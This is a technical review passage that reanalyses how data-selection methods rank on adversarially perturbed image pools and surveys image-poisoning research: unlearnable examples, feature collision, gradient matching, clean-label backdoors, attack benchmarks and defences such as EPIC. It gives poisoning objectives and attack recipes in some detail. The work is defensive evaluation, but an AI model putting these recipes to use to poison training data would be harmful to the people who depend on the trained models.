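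In other words, the two attacks would agree on which of two methods picked at random from the nine was better between 86 and 94 per cent of the time. However, tau gives every pair equal weight, so a swap between the two best methods, which could change what a practitioner uses, lowers it no more than a swap between the two worst.

These figures could mislead if the nine accuracies in a column came from different experiments. Acharya and colleagues do not say in their description of the set-up whether they reran the eight baselines or copied the numbers from *Moderate Coreset*. If they copied them, geometric median matching may have been tested on a different attacked pool from the baselines, and its lead would be less trustworthy. But leaving that method out hardly changes the agreement between attacks. Tau for the eight baselines alone is 0.79 and 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.86 and 0.71 on Tiny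 ImageNet.

### Which swaps may be noise

Across the four comparisons, 14 pairs of methods change order. Many of these pairs are so close that running another five seeds might restore their original order.

Each published accuracy comes with a ± figure. Acharya and colleagues call it a standard deviation in one caption, and the calculations here assume this applies to every ± figure. For two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over five runs each, the standard error of the gap between their averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. Two methods swap ranks only if the first is ahead under one attack and behind under the other, so both gaps must be checked against this threshold.

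The swap between random selection and geometric median matching on CIFAR-100 nearly passes. Under FGSM, geometric median matching leads by 2.06 points, which is more than eight standard errors and a solid result. Under PGD, random selection leads by 1.06 points. The standard deviations are 0.34 and 1.01, which give a standard error of 0.48 for the gap, so the lead is 2.2 standard errors. That is only suggestive, but it gives no support to the claim that geometric median matching is better under that attack.

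On CIFAR-100 at 20 per cent, the optimisation-based method rises to fourth place under FGSM, but the evidence supports only part of that rise. The method trails herding by 1.92 points under PGD and leads it by 1.44 under FGSM, both slightly more than two standard errors. Its leads over GraNd and self-supervised selection under FGSM are only 0.59 and 0.62 points, less than one standard error each, so fourth place is not secure. Its own accuracy does seem to depend on the attack, as it is 3.1 points higher under FGSM than under PGD (about 3.4 standard errors).

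No other swap exceeds two standard errors under both attacks. With only five runs per method, the conventional 5 per cent significance test requires more than two standard errors, and neither of these two swaps passes it under PGD. A few of the 14 swaps are also likely to look convincing by chance.

The choice of attack can change the gap between two methods even when a swap in their ranking is noise. On Tiny ImageNet at 20 per cent, self-supervised selection leads EL2N by 2.56 points under PGD, about seven standard errors. Under FGSM, EL2N leads by 0.23 points, which is effectively a tie. The swap means little, but the gap shrinks by far more than the spread between seeds. On CIFAR-100 at 20 per cent, geometric median matching leads Moderate-DS under both attacks, but its lead grows by 3.3 points from PGD to FGSM, an increase of nearly five times its standard error.

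These calculations cover only the variation between seeds. Acharya and colleagues do not say whether they generated a new attacked pool for each seed. If all five runs used the same perturbed images, the ± figures leave out the variation from rerunning the attack, and some of the gaps may be less reliable than they look.

### Comparison with a clean pool

A method can do well on an attacked pool because it copes with the attack or because it chooses useful images from any pool. The clean-pool results help to distinguish these explanations. The following table gives Kendall's tau for several pairs of rankings, calculated from Acharya and colleagues' published accuracies. In the damaged pool, 20 per cent of the images had noise, occlusion, low resolution, fog or motion blur. In the mislabelled pool, 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

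| Rankings compared | CIFAR-100, 20% kept | CIFAR-100, 30% | Tiny ImageNet, 20% | Tiny ImageNet, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and FGSM | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| PGD and clean | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| FGSM and clean | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| PGD and damaged images | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| PGD and wrong labels | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The ranking on the clean pool matches the PGD ranking about as closely as the FGSM ranking does, with an average tau of 0.79 compared with 0.81. So most of what the two attacked rankings share is also in the clean ranking. Damaged images and wrong labels usually reorder the methods more than a change from PGD to FGSM does. With wrong labels on CIFAR-100, for example, herding is second and forgetting is fourth at both the 20 and 30 per cent ratios. Under PGD, herding is sixth at both ratios, and forgetting is eighth at 20 per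 cent and seventh at 30 per cent.

Geometric median matching also outperforms the other methods most clearly when labels are wrong. With 20 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong and 20 per cent of the pool kept, it reached 52.6 per cent accuracy, ten points more than herding, the second-best method. Acharya and colleagues suggest that a mislabelled image tends to lie far from the other images in its supposed class, so their method is less likely to select it. A small adversarial perturbation leaves the label correct and may be much harder for a filter to detect.

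Geometric median matching looks worse when judged by its change in accuracy than by its rank. On CIFAR-100 at 30 per cent, PGD reduced its accuracy by 11.3 points, from 63.1 to 51.8, the largest fall of the nine methods. Moderate-DS lost 6.1 points and random selection lost 0.8. Geometric median matching led random selection by 9.5 points on the clean pool but trailed it by 1.1 under PGD. Under FGSM it lost 7.6 points, again the most of any method, but stayed 2.1 ahead of random selection.

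On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, geometric median matching's lead over random selection at 30 per cent grew from 3.4 points on the clean pool to 4.2 under PGD and 6.0 under FGSM. The results on the two datasets therefore conflict on whether the method tolerates these attacks unusually well or unusually badly, and the published settings don't explain why.

Some clean-pool figures look odd enough to make such before-and-after comparisons risky. When random selection kept 20 per cent of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 50.3 per cent with the clean pool to 43.2 under PGD and 44.2 under FGSM. It also fell to 43.1 per cent when only one image in twenty was damaged, and to 43.3 when one in ten was. A random subset of 10,000 images contains about 500 damaged ones in the milder case, and it is hard to see how they could lower accuracy by seven points. When 30 per cent was selected, the same damage did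 not lower accuracy, and the attacks lowered it by less than a point.

The clean accuracies also rise unevenly, by 3.4 points between ratios of 20 and 30 per cent and then by 10.7 points between 30 and 40. With one image in twenty damaged, both increases are between 10 and 11 points. The simplest explanation is that the clean figure at 20 per cent is too high, either by chance (its standard deviation is 3.2 points) or because those runs differed in some way. If so, neither attack did much harm to random selection on CIFAR-100. These results are a poor guide to whether PGD images can do serious damage as a deliberate poison.

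On Tiny ImageNet, some methods did better after an attack. At a ratio of 20 per cent, the optimisation-based method scored about 14 per cent with the clean pool and with all three levels of image damage, and nearly 15 per cent with a fifth of the labels wrong. It scored 19.3 per cent under PGD and 21.3 per cent under FGSM. Geometric median matching rose from 27.9 per cent with the clean pool to 29.7 per cent under FGSM, a gain of about eight standard errors. Random selection lost 1.6 points, though one would expect it to gain too if training on perturbed images had acted as useful data augmentation. Another possible explanation is that the attacked-pool runs differed from the others in some way the paper does not describe.

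Acharya and colleagues don't report accuracy after training on the whole of each attacked pool, so we can't tell how harmful the perturbed images were before any selection. They do report it for damaged images, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.1 per cent with no damage to 74.9 per cent with 20 per cent of the images damaged.

### Changing the final network

Acharya and colleagues repeated the PGD test on Tiny ImageNet. They still used a ResNet-50 to select the subset, but then trained either VGG-16, an older and simpler design, or ShuffleNet, a small network built for speed. Geometric median matching ranked first each time. Its lead over Moderate-DS at 20 per cent was 0.7 points with VGG-16, well within the spread between seeds, and 5.1 points with ShuffleNet.

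Tau between the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 rankings is 0.89 at a ratio of 20 per cent and 0.72 at 30 per cent. Between the ResNet-50 and ShuffleNet rankings, it is 0.83 at 20 per cent and 0.61 at 30 per cent. On the same dataset, tau between the PGD and FGSM rankings is 0.89 and 0.78 at these ratios, so the choice of final network affected the ranking at least as much as the choice of attack. The comparison of networks was not repeated with FGSM, so it is unclear whether the two attacks would agree as well on the other networks.

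Another experiment used ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 20 per cent. Geometric median matching scored 39.5 per cent on the attacked pool, nearly seven points ahead of Moderate-DS and only 1.4 points below its clean-pool result. The attacked-pool column is headed only "Adv. Attack", so the attack could be PGD, FGSM or both. The descriptions of the networks also conflict. The caption gives both ViT-S and ResNet-50 as the network trained on the subset, while the slides describe a ViT-S proxy and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

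## When do adversarial examples in the training set act as a strong poison?

In Acharya and colleagues' attacked-pool tests, PGD lowered clean accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points, and often by much less. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used PGD to cut a network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56 to 6.25 per cent, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. PGD can therefore be a weak or strong poison, depending on how the attacker runs it, how many images stay clean and how the victim trains.

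### Two different objectives

A poisoner wants a network trained on his perturbed images to fail on clean ones. Let δᵢ be the perturbation of training image xᵢ, within the budget ε, and let F(x; θ) be the network's prediction. His problem is

max over δ of E[L(F(x; θ(δ)), y)], where θ(δ) minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The average E runs over new, unmodified images, so δ matters only through the weights that training produces. To solve this directly, the attacker would have to trace the effect of every pixel through an entire training run, then do it again for each update of δ. FGSM and PGD work on an easier problem:

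max over δ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ)

Here θ* stands for the fixed weights of an already trained proxy.

Success on the second problem doesn't guarantee success on the first, because the new network trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels and might learn to classify both those images and clean ones. Adversarial training depends on this, but it keeps changing the perturbations, whereas a network trained on a poisoned pool only has to fit one fixed version of each image.

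### PGD images as poisons

Fowl and colleagues substituted the second problem for the first. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on clean CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. They then perturbed all 50,000 training images with 250 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, and trained new networks on the perturbed images for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was 6 to 11 per cent across five network designs. With half the budget, it was 34 to 53 per cent.

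The number of steps made a large difference, as the clean accuracies (in per cent) for two of the five designs show.

| Attack on the training images | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56 | 94.68 |
| FGSM | 76.35 | 47.50 |
| PGD-50 | 16.53 | 18.51 |
| PGD-100 | 9.87 | 11.66 |
| PGD-250 | 6.25 | 7.03 |

On ResNet-18, FGSM and PGD-250 differ by 70 points, while FGSM and PGD differ by an average of 1.4 points in Acharya and colleagues' results. The PGD attacks also applied random image transformations while computing the perturbations, which the FGSM attack may not have done. The transformations explain little of the 70-point gap, because a similar iterative attack without them still brought ResNet-18 down to 6.96 per cent.

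The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 99.99 per cent of its perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16 per cent of the same images without their perturbations. Fowl and colleagues explain this by the features that PGD adds. If the attack pushes photographs of frogs towards "truck" while their label stays "frog", a new network learns that these truck-like features indicate a frog and then classifies clean trucks as frogs. To test this explanation, they relabelled every perturbed image with the class that the proxy assigned to it. Clean accuracy rose to between 76 and 79 per cent, so the perturbed images did contain useful information, but about a class other than their original label.

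The direction of the perturbation matters as well. An untargeted perturbation moves an image towards any wrong class, while a class-targeted one moves all the images of a class towards the same wrong class. (The aim is still to lower overall accuracy, not to change one particular prediction.) If g(y) is the wrong class assigned to class y, the attacker solves

min over δ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ))

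On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, untargeted and class-targeted perturbations worked about equally well as poisons. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, untargeted perturbations lowered accuracy from 66.6 to 36.6 per cent, and class-targeted ones lowered it to 1.5 per cent. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack pushed many images towards a few classes, so the added features gave the new network little information about the labels. The results of untargeted poisoning also varied between attempts, and the published figures come from one of the better attempts.

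### Perturbations that lower the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, made training images easier for a network instead of harder. Their error-minimising perturbations solve

min over θ of E[min over δ of L(F(x + δ; θ), y)]

One poisoning method alternates between training a proxy model for a limited number of steps and perturbing the images using PGD with its sign reversed, so that each PGD step lowers the loss. It stops once the proxy's error rate falls below a threshold. A new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 19.9 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 94.8 per cent for one trained on the originals.

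Perturbations that make training images easier to classify can harm training, because an image changes a network's weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's raw score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. If a perturbation raises p from 0.6 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from −0.4 to −0.01, and the image has a fortieth of its former influence on that score. Once the network can predict the label from the perturbation, further training on the image teaches it little about what the object, such as a truck, looks like. Test images don't contain the perturbation, so the network can't classify them.

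A related explanation, which Ye, Su and Qian (2025) describe as the predominant one in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, is that the perturbations give the network a shortcut. Earlier researchers had found that a linear classifier could separate the perturbations of different classes almost perfectly. Even random patterns can provide a shortcut if every image in a class gets the same pattern. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) used such patterns in *Better Safe Than Sorry* to cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 10.1 per cent, although Huang and colleagues found that stopping training early could avoid much of the damage.

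Lowering the loss on a fixed network is a weaker attack. When Tao and colleagues used a fully trained proxy to compute loss-lowering perturbations for each image, clean accuracy fell only to 61.4 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for class-targeted adversarial perturbations. This is probably because a fully trained network, unlike the still-learning proxy that Huang and colleagues used, already has a low loss on most of its training images, so the perturbations can lower it only slightly.

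Tao and colleagues also compared the two directions in a simple mathematical model. In one example, each image has one strong feature that averages 1 for trucks and −1 for ships, and 10,000 weak features that average 0.01 for trucks and −0.01 for ships, all with a variance of 1. The best classifier for this clean data is 92.1 per cent accurate. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.02 could reverse the weak features, so that they average −0.01 for trucks and 0.01 for ships. The best classifier for the altered data would be 50 per cent accurate on clean data. If the attacker instead strengthened the weak features to average 0.03 for trucks and −0.03 for ships, accuracy on clean data would be 89.7 per cent, because the classifier would give those features too much weight but still give them the correct sign. Tao and colleagues prove that both changes reduce accuracy in this model and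 that reversing the features always reduces it more.

Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising perturbations, computed separately for each image with 20 steps of PGD, and found that the network still learnt well. This seems to contradict Fowl and colleagues' result. One plausible reason for the difference is the number of steps, since Fowl and colleagues used 250 and their poison was weaker with fewer, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. If the attack scripts that Acharya and colleagues presumably used ran only a few untargeted steps, the mild damage in their tests is less surprising.

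### The proxy and the training recipe

The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. Fowl and colleagues' perturbations reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.7 per cent when they came from a ResNet-50 proxy, and to 18.5 per cent when they came from a VGG-19. But an adversarially trained proxy produced a poor poison, and the ResNet-18 still reached 81.8 per cent. Such proxies rely on features that small perturbations can't easily change, so the attack adds fewer of the fragile features that mislead an ordinary network.

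How the victim treats the images can matter even more. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested nine poisons on CIFAR-10 under common settings. The table shows clean accuracy (%) for four of them after ordinary training, two simple ways of processing the images, and adversarial training.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Greyscale | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
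| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 20.78 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 82.51 |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.47 | 92.27 | 85.44 | 77.46 |
| Adversarial (Fowl and colleagues) | 6.27 | 11.01 | 84.08 | 79.92 |
| One-pixel | 14.69 | 19.88 | 78.48 | 14.95 |

Converting the images to greyscale removed nearly all the damage from error-minimising perturbations but little of the damage from adversarial ones. JPEG compression reduced the damage from both, and it worked better than adversarial training against six of the nine poisons. An evaluator who saved an attacked pool as JPEG files could therefore weaken the poison before applying any selection rule, and might credit the rule for the result.

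The damage can also be specific to one task. Ye and colleagues trained networks on Taskonomy, a dataset with several tasks for each image, and found that existing poisons did little harm to tasks such as dividing an image into regions.

### When part of the pool stays clean

Including a small share of clean images in the training set removes most of the damage. Fowl and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each mixed clean and perturbed CIFAR-10 images, and compared training on the mixture with training on the clean images alone. This table shows the clean accuracies in per cent. The error-minimising results are for perturbations computed separately for each image.

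| Share of pool perturbed | Adversarial: clean part only | Adversarial: whole pool | Error-minimising: clean part only | Error-minimising: whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 93.75 | 94.38 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | – | – |
| 60% | – | – | 89.77 | 91.90 |
| 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 84.30 | 86.85 |
| 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 | – | – |
| 100% | – | 6.25 | – | 19.93 |

*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) left only 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 clean. Accuracy ranged from 75.6 to 84.2 per cent across three poisons.

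The "clean part only" columns show the accuracy a perfect filter would achieve by keeping all the clean images and nothing else. It would gain at most 0.3 points over using the whole pool, and in most rows it would lose accuracy. These poisons work mainly by leaving the network no clean images to learn from, so when only part of the pool is perturbed, there is little lost accuracy for a filter to recover.

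Data selection fixes the size of the subset, so each perturbed image selected takes the place of a clean one. Suppose the attacker perturbs half of a pool of 50,000 images and the selection ratio is 20 per cent. A random subset would contain about 5,000 clean images, while a perfect filter would choose 10,000. In Fowl and colleagues' clean-only runs, training on 5,000 images gave 82.3 per cent accuracy and training on 10,000 gave 87.9 per cent. If the perturbed images contribute nothing, perfect filtering would therefore improve accuracy by about 5.6 points over random selection. A bad rule could do much worse than random selection by filling the subset entirely with perturbed images, which would recreate the fully poisoned case. These estimates come from experiments without selection, but they suggest that the test is most informative when the pool has enough clean images to fill the subset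 and enough perturbed ones to lower accuracy if they are selected.

Newer poisons are designed to remain harmful when some images are clean. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports a common belief that 20 per cent clean data is enough to neutralise this kind of attack, and claims to present an attack that remains effective despite the clean data. The poison in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) has a more modest effect. When it covered 10 to 30 per cent of the pool, accuracy was slightly lower than with the clean images alone. At higher shares, the perturbed images raised accuracy slightly, but by less than images from rival poisons did.

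### Adversarial training as a remedy

If a filter can't find enough clean images, the engineer can try to learn from the perturbed ones. Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training has a sound basis here. Let D be the distribution of clean data and D̂ the distribution after the attacker has moved each image by at most ε. For any classifier f,

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂)

The left side is the classifier's expected loss on clean data. The right side is its expected loss on the perturbed data after each image is moved again, by up to ε, to where the loss is highest. The inequality holds because every clean image lies within ε of its perturbed version, so the highest loss in that range is at least the loss on the clean image. Adversarial training lowers the right side, and therefore the upper bound on the clean loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though, because the right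 side may still be large.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, six poisons left ordinarily trained networks with between 9.4 and 61.4 per cent clean accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD raised this to between 82.8 and 86.7 per cent. But it also lowered accuracy on an unpoisoned pool from 94.6 to 85.2 per cent, so an engineer who uses it as a precaution loses about nine points if there was no attack. The loss can be larger on harder data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1 to 47.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet. Adversarial training also requires extra gradient computations.

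The guarantee requires the engineer's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, but a smaller budget is often enough in practice. When Tao and colleagues limited the total length of each perturbation to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each pixel, the best training budget was about 0.25 for two poisons, 0.4 for two others and 0.1 for random patterns. The engineer must also guess what kind of change the attacker made. The one-pixel poison in Qin and colleagues' benchmark changes a single pixel by a large amount. This puts the clean image outside the range that adversarial training covers, and accuracy stayed at 15 per cent.

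Attackers can also design poisons to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) looks for perturbations that keep the loss low even after the engineer attacks the image again, which turns Huang and colleagues' min-min problem into a min-min-max one. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), this poison and a later one are effective only when the engineer's budget is less than half the attacker's, while another works only when the engineer's budget is large. The same paper proposes a poison, MI-UE, and reports that it has strong effects at both small and large budgets.

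Published drops in accuracy can exaggerate how well a poison survives adversarial training. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network adversarially trained on poisoned images reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original images. That baseline appears to use ordinary training, so some of the gap would remain even if the images were clean, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy.

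## How should selection be tested as a defence against purpose-built poisons?

Poisons meant to lower overall accuracy lose most of their effect when a modest share of the pool stays clean, but targeted poisons and backdoors can work when 1 per cent of the pool or less is poisoned. To stop such an attack, a selection rule may have to find a few hundred poisoned images among tens of thousands.

### Poisons aimed at one image

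The earlier attack that makes a network mistake one particular frog for a truck is called feature collision, and comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Given the frog photograph t and a truck photograph b, the attacker looks for the poison

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the feature vector just before the network's last layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the frog's, the second keeps its pixels close to the truck's, and β sets the balance.

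Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, in which an engineer takes a network trained on other data, freezes it as a feature extractor and trains only a new last layer. They targeted each of 1,099 test images of dogs and fish in turn, and a single poison succeeded every time, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The task favoured the attacker, because the last layer had more weights than there were training images and could fit almost any labels. When they retrained every layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a single poison failed because the early layers changed and moved its features back among those of its own class. Using about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, raised the success rate to as much as 60 per cent.

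Feature collision also requires the attacker to know f. The convex polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), relaxes this requirement by using several poisons whose feature vectors surround the frog's. If a linear last layer labels all the poisons "truck", it must also label any weighted average of their feature vectors "truck". The attacker perturbs a few truck images until the frog's feature vector is such an average on several proxy networks, and hopes the same holds on the victim's network.

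Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this search stops as soon as the frog is barely inside. If features were single numbers and two poisons lay at 0 and 10, a frog at 0.1 would count as surrounded, but a slightly different network could put it outside. A frog at 5 has room to spare. Their attack gives all k poisons equal weight, which puts the frog at the centre:

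min over x₁, …, xₖ of Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The objective has one term for each proxy network fᵢ, and no pixel may change by more than ε. Fixing the weights removes a slow part of the search. The convex polytope attack took about 17 GPU-hours to make five poisons, and Bullseye Polytope was 11 to 12 times faster.

These attacks were designed for transfer learning. Gradient matching, from Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, is meant for networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could add the frog to the training set with the label "truck", its gradient would push the weights the way he wants. He can't, so he perturbs correctly labelled trucks until their combined gradient points in the same direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the frog labelled "truck", and let s be the sum of the poisons' own training gradients. He minimises

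B = 1 − ⟨g, s⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

which is 0 when the directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles. If they agree closely enough throughout training, steps that lower the loss on the poisons also make the network more inclined to call the frog a truck.

The attacker trains one clean proxy, chooses the truck images to poison and adds random perturbations within ε. He then repeatedly shifts, crops or flips the images, calculates B and adjusts the pixels to lower it. After several restarts, he keeps the set with the lowest B. The optimisation takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. Geiping and colleagues put an earlier method for the same setting at 8,893 epochs. They compromised a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet by altering 0.1 per cent of the images by at most 8 brightness levels.

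### Backdoors with correct labels

The simplest backdoor attack puts a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to "truck", but a careful reviewer would notice the wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) instead patched images of trucks and left the labels alone. A network can recognise an ordinary truck without the patch and so tends not to learn it, so they first made the trucks harder to classify, for example with adversarial perturbations. The network then relies on the patch, and the attacker can later add it to an image of a frog to have the frog classified as a truck.

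PGD can supply those perturbations, but it is only the first stage of the attack and isn't strictly necessary. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) includes versions that omit it and poison more images to compensate.

Two other backdoor attacks keep the patch out of the training set. The hidden-trigger attack perturbs truck images so that their features collide with those of patched frog images. Sleeper Agent uses the gradient-matching objective to do the equivalent with gradients.

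### Why noise on the pool is not a substitute

FGSM and PGD raise the loss of each training image separately, whereas gradient matching adjusts the combined gradient of hundreds of poisons and Bullseye Polytope adjusts the average position of its poisons in feature space. FGSM and PGD also have no target image or trigger, so a test on a pool of images they have perturbed has no intended prediction from which to calculate an attack success rate.

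A selection rule could therefore do well against noise and badly against poisons. PGD gives images a high loss on the network it was run on, so a rule that drops high-loss images may remove many of them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence from pools containing targeted poisons. This removed many clean images but failed to eliminate the poisons that made the attacks work.

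### Attack rankings under equal conditions

An evaluator who wants to use purpose-built poisons must first find one that works. In the benchmark *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021, first released in 2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues showed how much an attack's success depends on the set-up. They recreated four attacks roughly as their inventors had tested them, then changed one feature at a time. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, mostly from 100 trials.

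| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, with random crops and flips | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Feature extractor trained on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
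| Victim's architecture unknown | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Some entries match the first row because the original set-up already had that feature. (The paper's text also gives 19 per cent for the convex polytope attack with the standard optimiser.) Random crops and flips, which are routine in image training, made the clean-label backdoor almost useless. Feature collision was the strongest attack in its original setting but close to the weakest against a ResNet-18.

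The benchmark gives every attack the same budget of 8/255 and the same randomly chosen targets. In the CIFAR-10 transfer tests, 25 of the 2,500 training images are poisons. From scratch, it is 500 of 50,000. TinyImageNet tests allow 250 poisons. In the white-box transfer tests the victim uses the very feature extractor that the attacker was given, while the black-box figures are averages over two networks he hasn't seen. These are the success rates in per cent:

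| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box transfer | CIFAR-10, black-box transfer | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, white-box transfer | TinyImageNet, black-box transfer | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
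| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The TinyImageNet success rates of 100, 49, 14, 3 and 3 per cent come from the setting most favourable to the attacker, a frozen VGG16 with known weights. Against unfamiliar networks, the same attacks succeeded between 0.5 and 10.5 per cent of the time. Feature collision did better than convex polytope on TinyImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10. An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for the weaker attacks, such as 16 per cent instead of 22 for feature collision, but Bullseye Polytope leads by a wide margin in both sets of figures.

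When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching was the only attack that worked. Its success rate averaged 26 per cent, ranging from 8 per cent on VGG11 to 45 per cent on ResNet-18. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope led by 12 points, but each attack had only 25 trials. The standard error of each rate is about 10 points, so the lead doesn't settle which attack is stronger.

The low backdoor scores no longer reflect the threat. *Narcissus* (2022) reports an effective clean-label backdoor that poisons only 0.05 per cent of the training set and requires knowledge of only one class. *Checkerboard* (2026) builds its trigger from a formula, without a proxy or any training data, and reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks with bounded perturbations.

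### Dropping isolated images

Yang and colleagues designed a selection method, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), specifically against these poisons. They first searched for the smallest set of poisons that made an attack succeed. Against a network trained from scratch, only about 40 of 500 gradient-matching poisons (8 per cent) were needed. In transfer learning, where the attacker has far fewer dimensions to match, about 90 per cent of the Bullseye Polytope poisons were effective.

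The evaluator therefore has to train a network on the data the filter keeps and check whether the attack on the target still succeeds. Counting the poisons removed is not enough, because a filter could remove 90 per cent of the 500 and leave the 40 that matter, while one that removed only those 40 would defeat the attack.

According to Yang and colleagues, effective poisons give themselves away early in training. Each starts as a different truck image and has a gradient that moves towards the frog's along its own path. For a while its gradient resembles neither those of ordinary trucks nor those of the other effective poisons. EPIC looks for such isolated images as follows:

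1. Train the network on the whole pool for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs (when training from scratch).
2. For every image, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. This is a cheap substitute for the gradient of all the weights.
3. Within each class, choose a set of medoids, which are actual images picked so that every image in the class has a medoid with a similar gradient. The medoids make up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the data.
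4. Assign each image to its nearest medoid, and drop every medoid that has no image assigned to it except itself.
5. Train on the remaining images for a few epochs, then repeat from step 2.

Finding the best medoids exactly is intractable, so EPIC adds them greedily. If 10 per cent of the images are medoids, a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images has 500 medoids and an average of ten images per group, so a group of one is unusual.

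Some ordinary selection rules would treat the same images differently. Craig, the gradient-matching rule, also picks medoids in gradient space, but it trains on them and weights each by the size of its group. An isolated poison that became a medoid would stay in the subset, though with the smallest possible weight.

The next table shows EPIC's results on CIFAR-10, all in per cent.

| Attack | Training | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with |
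|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45 | 1 | 94.95 | 90.26 |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.54 | 11.55 | 94.42 | 88.28 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 86 | 1 | 94.69 | 94.80 |
| Feature collision | Transfer | 40 | 0 | 94.68 | 94.81 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning all layers | 80 | 0 | 92.24 | 92.38 |

EPIC barely reduced accuracy in transfer learning, but lowered it by 4.7 to 6.1 points when models were trained from scratch. Using more medoids makes the defence stricter. In 200-epoch training runs against gradient matching, raising the share of medoids from 10 to 30 per cent reduced attack success from 2.3 to 0.7 per cent and accuracy from 92.5 to 87.1 per cent. Sleeper Agent still succeeded against EPIC about one time in nine, though it had twice the perturbation budget of the gradient-matching attack.

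Several of the zero success rates come from few trials. On TinyImageNet, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40 per cent to zero, but the test used only ten poisoned datasets. An attack with a true success rate of 20 per cent would still have about a one in nine chance of failing all ten times. The gradient-matching result is much more reliable because it comes from 100 datasets.

Older filters did worse against gradient matching. Deep k-NN, from *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), removes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours in feature space. In a 40-epoch test, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 25 to 21 per cent. Aghakhani and colleagues found that it can completely stop Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, but only by removing 5 per cent of the training data when 1 per cent was poisoned.

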